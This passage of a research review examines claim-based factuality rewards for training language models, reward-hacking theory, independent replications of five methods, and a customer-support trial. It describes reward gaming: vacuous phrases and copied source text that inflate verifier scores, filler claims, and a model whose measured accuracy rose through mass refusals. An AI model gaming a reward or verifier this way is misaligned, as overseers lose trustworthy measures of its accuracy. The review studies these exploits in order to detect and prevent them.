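Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that raise a verifier's score regardless of the source. They searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each verifier for unusually common word pairs, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary entails the information in the document.

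Neither phrase contains any facts, but four verifiers, including AlignScore and the original MiniCheck, gave them scores more than 0.2 higher on average than real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one example, chosen for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The scores from a verifier made by prompting GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

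Copied text similarly inflated the scores from most of the verifiers. Adding random sentences from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score at least as much as correcting the error did.

Splitting a text into claims gives some protection, because the extractor would either drop such a phrase or list it as a separate claim, where it would be filler but wouldn't make a false claim look better. A yes-or-no cutoff also helps, since even the false claim about water scored just below MiniCheck's threshold of 0.5. Neither protects against certain wording within a claim raising its score.

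The newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck also accepts sentences more often when they resemble the source. Pham and colleagues used it to check authored, non-vacuous sentences from untrained models. It accepted 91.4% of the third closest in wording to a passage and 74.8% of the third least similar. Some of this gap is justified, because human annotators also found fewer errors in sentences that copied more. These results don't show how the verifier treats empty phrases, so a team planning to use a newer verifier should repeat Ramprasad and Wallace's test, which only requires scoring a few fixed phrases against several hundred sources.

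### Why a KL penalty is not enough

General research on reward hacking suggests that no small repair will make an imperfect score completely safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that when any policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Claim F1 ranks some notes differently from how a doctor would, so some policy must have a higher F1 than another but write worse notes. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

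Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how the problem develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained policies on proxies, which were weaker imitations of that model. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their scores from the proxies kept rising, while their scores from the original reward model rose and then fell. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

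The factor *e*^(*reward*/β) from the argument for Binary RAR applies here too. With Pham's β of 0.04, an answer that scores 0.99 gains a factor of about 20 over one that scores 0.87. The factor is the same whether the higher score comes from better grounding or from copying. Raising β to 0.4 reduces it to 1.35 in both cases.

Pham and colleagues conclude from this formula that no value of β would remove the exploits, though they trained with only one value above zero. A stronger penalty can still help if it slows a harmful change more than a useful one, as it did with the very short answers under Binary RAR.

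Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identified a more extreme failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can earn a very high reward under a KL penalty without being any better than the original model. F1 can't produce enormous errors because it never exceeds 1. But the paper's reassuring result for milder errors assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality, and a preference for copied or vacuous text breaks that assumption. Pham and colleagues also cite Shapira and colleagues (2026) and Moya and colleagues (2026) as evidence that optimisation amplifies biases already present in a reward.

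### Which exploits F1 prevents

Most of these exploits appeared under rewards other than claim F1, so their effect on F1 has to be worked out from the formula.

| Exploit | Effect on claim F1 | Rewards under which training produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing less or refusing | Usually lowers it, because recall falls | Supported share, all-or-nothing grounding |
| Idle claims | Raises it slightly, through precision | Precision, rubric coverage |
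| Repetition | Raises it slightly, through precision | A factuality rating, F1 on critiques |
| Copying the source | Can raise it to 1 | Supported share |
| Vacuous sentences | Raises it slightly if added to a good text, but they score 0 alone | Supported share |
| Favoured wording | Can raise both precision and recall | Graded ratings of whole responses |

F1 removes the incentive to refuse or to write only vacuous sentences. Llama's answer "A film was made" would have a precision of 1 but an F1 of 0, because it would cover no important claim. F1 also seems to work better than a simple average of precision and recall. Coverage was 32.5% when the FORK team used F1 and 26.2% when they used a simple average, because higher precision made up for the missing content in the average.

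Padding and repetition still raise F1 slightly, as they did in the headache note. Dropping duplicates and counting only relevant claims towards precision, as FORK does, would remove most of that gain.

Copying is the largest gap in the reward, but it is probably less likely in clinical notes than in answers from web passages. Training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, and untrained Qwen already copied well over a third of its words on ASQA. A model that turns a first-person conversation into a third-person note has fewer chances to copy five words in a row.

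Wording that the verifier favours may be harder to detect. It can affect F1 through both precision and recall, since both depend on the verifier. A note that reuses the dialogue's vocabulary could score higher on both.

The clinical experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues shows no clear sign of these exploits, but its short training does little to rule them out. Their policy wrote at most 7,200 notes, and Qwen's answers had already shrunk by the time it had written about 7,400 of them. The researchers could easily have checked by comparing the share of copied words before and after training, which doesn't require a language model.

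## Whether the gains hold under independent tests

Most published gains come from tests that the reward designers ran themselves. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of five methods for training factual accuracy. They rebuilt each method twice, first following its original paper as closely as possible and then using one shared model and benchmark for all five.

Three of the methods appeared earlier: FLAME, KnowRL, and the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO. FactAlign trains on stored answers labelled good or bad, with additional labels for individual sentences. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and trains with PPO, an online algorithm that predates GRPO.

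### Rebuilding the original experiments

No method reproduced in full, but the reasons differ.

In a replication by Amatya's team, FLAME's biography score was 54.2, higher than the published 47.9. Its advantage over ordinary preference training was 2.6 points, about half the published 5.6. The replication did not support the claim that FLAME preserves general helpfulness, as its win rate was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. The team had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain part of the difference in win rate.

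FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. When the team retrained a smaller model, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original paper reports a 24.8-point rise. The retraining left out the general chat data that FactAlign mixes in. This omission probably explains much of the gap, because the original paper's version without that data didn't improve either.

KnowRL's published gain reappeared, but it reflects more refusals rather than more knowledge. On a set of 500 short questions, the released model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

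The team tested FAITH without its final retrieval stage. PPO produced a gain of 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 for the same reduced version in the original paper, and the model almost never refused a question.

In an independent test, FactGRPO's precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. The published gains were 21 and 20 percentage points, respectively. The number of supported claims fell in the independent test but rose in the original results.

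Amatya's team wrote to all five groups about mismatches between their papers and their released materials. Only the FAITH group had replied by publication. It supplied the missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that the matching configuration was lost.

### One model, one benchmark

For the shared comparison, Amatya's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored long answers with VeriScore. They also computed a version of the score that gives no credit for claims irrelevant to the question. The table shows the results for 490 biographies.

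| Training | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision with relevance filter | F1@20 with relevance filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model are statistically significant. The first, in FAITH's filtered precision, is an artefact of its imitation stage, which uses short answers to quiz questions and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The second, FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in filtered F1, is not significant if *K* is 23 instead of 20. On Alpaca-Fact, no method was significantly better than the untrained model.

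On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model's 41.6%. FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%. Nearly all of FactGRPO's loss occurred before reinforcement learning, in the imitation stage, which left the model at 23.6%.

Online and offline training did about equally well. In both groups, the training after imitation changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points, and none of these changes was significant. Amatya's team believes that imitation sets the format and length of the answers, leaving little for later training to change. The later training was also short, which could also explain the small changes.

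### How much the null result means

The comparison trained small adapters, a limited set of added parameters, instead of the whole model. Each method had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Training for the shared comparison took about 140 GPU-hours in total.

Some methods were also at a disadvantage. FLAME is supposed to train a model to imitate its own answers to factual questions, but here the model imitated answers from Llama-2-70B, an older model. KnowRL and FAITH have rewards designed for short questions with known answers. Their poor results on biographies are evidence against using them as general methods, but not against claim-based rewards.

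Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published training. They accept that their result shows the method's limits only at that amount of training.

The short reinforcement-learning run can't be the only reason the results differ, because they already differed after the imitation stage. In the original study, that stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya's team used the same 3,000 examples, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact. The training setup or the evaluation may be responsible. The untrained model scored nine points higher on biographies in the new test, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

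Luo and colleagues rebuilt this reward on the same Llama model and found no precision gain either. Neither team is known to have matched the original amount of training, so the published gain is unconfirmed but not refuted.

### Choices that move scores more than training

Several decisions about measurement changed the scores by more than any plausible effect of the training.

| Choice | Effect on the score | Effect on the comparison |
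| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving no credit for irrelevant claims | Precision falls 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact | FactGRPO drops from first on Alpaca-Fact to joint last among the models that give long answers |
| Checking against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls about 20 points | FLAME and FactGRPO move from below the untrained model to above it |
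| Raising *K* from 5 to 29 on biographies | The untrained model's F1@K falls from 0.442 to 0.331 | Order unchanged |
| Excluding answers without claims instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% | FAITH moves from last to first |
| Replacing the judge of short answers | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change | The two large losses remain |

*K* is the least worrying of these. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues don't use it because they consider it semi-arbitrary. But all the models' scores fall together as *K* rises, so a team can safely compare models if it fixes *K* in advance and doesn't compare its scores with those in other papers.

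The evidence source matters more because it changes which method looks better. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so checking against Wikipedia favours a model that keeps to encyclopedic facts.

Extracting claims adds noise to the scores. When Amatya's team scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. In the FactAlign experiment, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart (confidence interval −2.1 to 5.0). The team's first estimate of FactAlign's gain, 2.7 points, was within that range. They then scored both models in one session on 190 prompts and found almost the same gain, with a narrower interval of 1.3 to 4.2.

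Godbole and Jia's *Verify with Caution* compared five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found similar problems. The metrics gave inconsistent results and often misestimated a system's accuracy. They were also biased against heavily paraphrased text, so a model that learned to copy its source could appear to improve.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) examines methods that change how a trained model chooses its words. These methods don't train on claim scores, but their evaluations have the same weaknesses. One learned add-on appeared to gain 7.5 points on TruthfulQA under a loose test but lost 2.0 under a strict one, a loss small enough to be chance. Its score was 3 points below the ordinary model's with one judge and 21 points below with another.

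Sun attributes much of the apparent gain to test questions in the training data. That explanation is doubtful, because a similar amount of overlap lowered the score by 1.5 points in another of Sun's experiments. The effect of sample size is clearer, since having a model criticise and revise its own answer raised its score by 12.0 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

Sun also calculates that even 817 questions can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than 4.8 points. Amatya's team used the same 817 questions, so they could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points on that test.

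### Filler claims and a human audit

Amatya's team also counted how many of the 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim. The count was between 178 and 223 for each method that answered at length, but only one for FAITH.

Some of FactGRPO's answers consisted mostly of filler. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 for the factual part of the reward. With the relevance term, a better answer could have earned at most 0.1 more for relevance.

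Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward clearly has the flaw, but there is little evidence that their training made the problem worse. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the bottom of the range for the methods that answered at length. Its biographies averaged 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.4 for FactGRPO and 4.0 for the untrained model. A tenth of the training may be too little for the policy to learn to exploit the flaw.

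Two members of the team then checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. Where they agreed, the verifier was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so measured precision is probably too low.

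VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's average biography, or 43%. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones really have support, the true share is about 62%. In the earlier notation for verifier errors, *a* is then 0.68 and *b* is 0.03, which gives a slope of 0.65. A real improvement of ten points would therefore raise the score by about 6.5, so the score would understate a training gain but still show a large one. This rough estimate assumes that the audited claims are typical, although the team balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims.

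The relevance filter is also too strict. The annotators agreed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits on how much irrelevant claims inflate precision.

A few human raters can estimate overall error rates more reliably than they can tell two similar models apart. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, part of a project that repeats published human evaluations, two raters reassessed the factual accuracy of generated scientific texts. They found overall error rates similar to the original study's, but their ranking of the models agreed only weakly with the original ranking.

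### A test with real customers

The strongest evidence that a claim-based reward can improve grounding in practice comes from customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes an agent at the company T-Tech that looks up rules and customer records before answering questions about a referral programme. The reward checks the claims in the agent's answer against what it retrieved, and measures how many of the verified claims in a human operator's reply the answer covers.

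The team first compared simple versions of the reward. GPT-5.5 flagged hallucinations in 24.8% of text answers from the model trained on precision alone, 32.5% from the one trained on F1 and 76.7% from the one trained on coverage. The share of responses that addressed the customer's need rose in the same order, from 61.8% to 68.3% and 86.8%. F1 was a compromise between precision and coverage here.

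The team then changed the main part of the reward to precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage), which still gives some reward to a grounded answer that covers none of the operator's claims. With the other terms unchanged, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.2% under F1 to 12.3%, and slightly more responses addressed the customer's need.

A nine-day randomised trial with about 19,000 customers compared the final agent with one trained to imitate GPT-5.5. Professional assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each agent. They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitation agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. Critical errors were also less common, at 3.1% for the imitation agent and 0.9% for the final agent. The final agent didn't achieve this by answering less, since it had replied with text to 88.9% of requests in an earlier offline test, compared with 60.2% for the imitation agent.

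This is good evidence because both agents started from the same model and real customers wrote the questions. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the claim score, because the final reward also penalised mistakes that assessors had found in earlier versions. That penalty probably explains some of the fall in critical errors. The domain is also narrow, with a knowledge base of only 47,000 tokens.

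A third agent in the trial shows how an automatic measure can mislead. Its reward was based partly on how closely it followed templates of good operator replies. A judge model calibrated on human preferences chose this agent's answers over the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, the third agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

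### What a sound test needs

These results suggest several requirements for testing a model trained on claim scores:

- **A different verifier.** It should come from another model family and score the old and new models' texts in the same session.
- **Claim counts and refusal rates.** KnowRL's accuracy and FAITH's precision both looked like improvements until Amatya's team counted what was left in the answers.
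- **A relevance check.** For a clinical note, this means asking whether each added claim belongs in the note.
- **Human ratings.** The raters shouldn't know which model wrote which text.
- **Several training runs.** Confidence intervals over test questions don't include the variation between runs.

The table applies these requirements to four of the main experiments and to the shared comparison by Amatya's team.

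| Experiment | Separate verifier | Counts and refusals | Relevance | Human ratings | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jhaveri and colleagues, clinical notes | Not for the main scores; GPT-5 as second judge | Neither | Not tested | None | One result per setting |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, open questions | Different models, same family | Claim counts only | GPT-4o compares whole answers | None | One result per setting |
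| Pham and colleagues, retrieved passages | Yes, from other families | Both | Judges compare whole answers | Two annotators, blind | Several for some models, one per rival method |
| T-Tech, customer support | GPT-5.5 and human assessors | Share of text answers | Match with the customer's need | Professional assessors | One result per reward |
| Amatya and colleagues, shared comparison | VeriScore, also used in FactGRPO's reward | Both | Claim by claim | 300 claims | One per method |

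The clinical study meets the fewest requirements, so it needs an outside check more than the others do.

In the experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a version of Llama 3 checked the claims in both training and testing, so the two verifiers may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that training against one checking system could fit the model to that system's quirks.

Pham and colleagues come closest to a full test. Every training run of their method lowered the error rate on all five question sets. Two verifiers not used in training also accepted a larger share of the sentences the new models wrote. This was true in all 20 settings for one verifier and in 19 for the other.

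Cost is the usual reason for leaving out human checks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per response and call this prohibitive. At that price, checking 100 answers each from the untrained and trained models would cost $800, which is small compared with the cost of a training run on 72 H100s.
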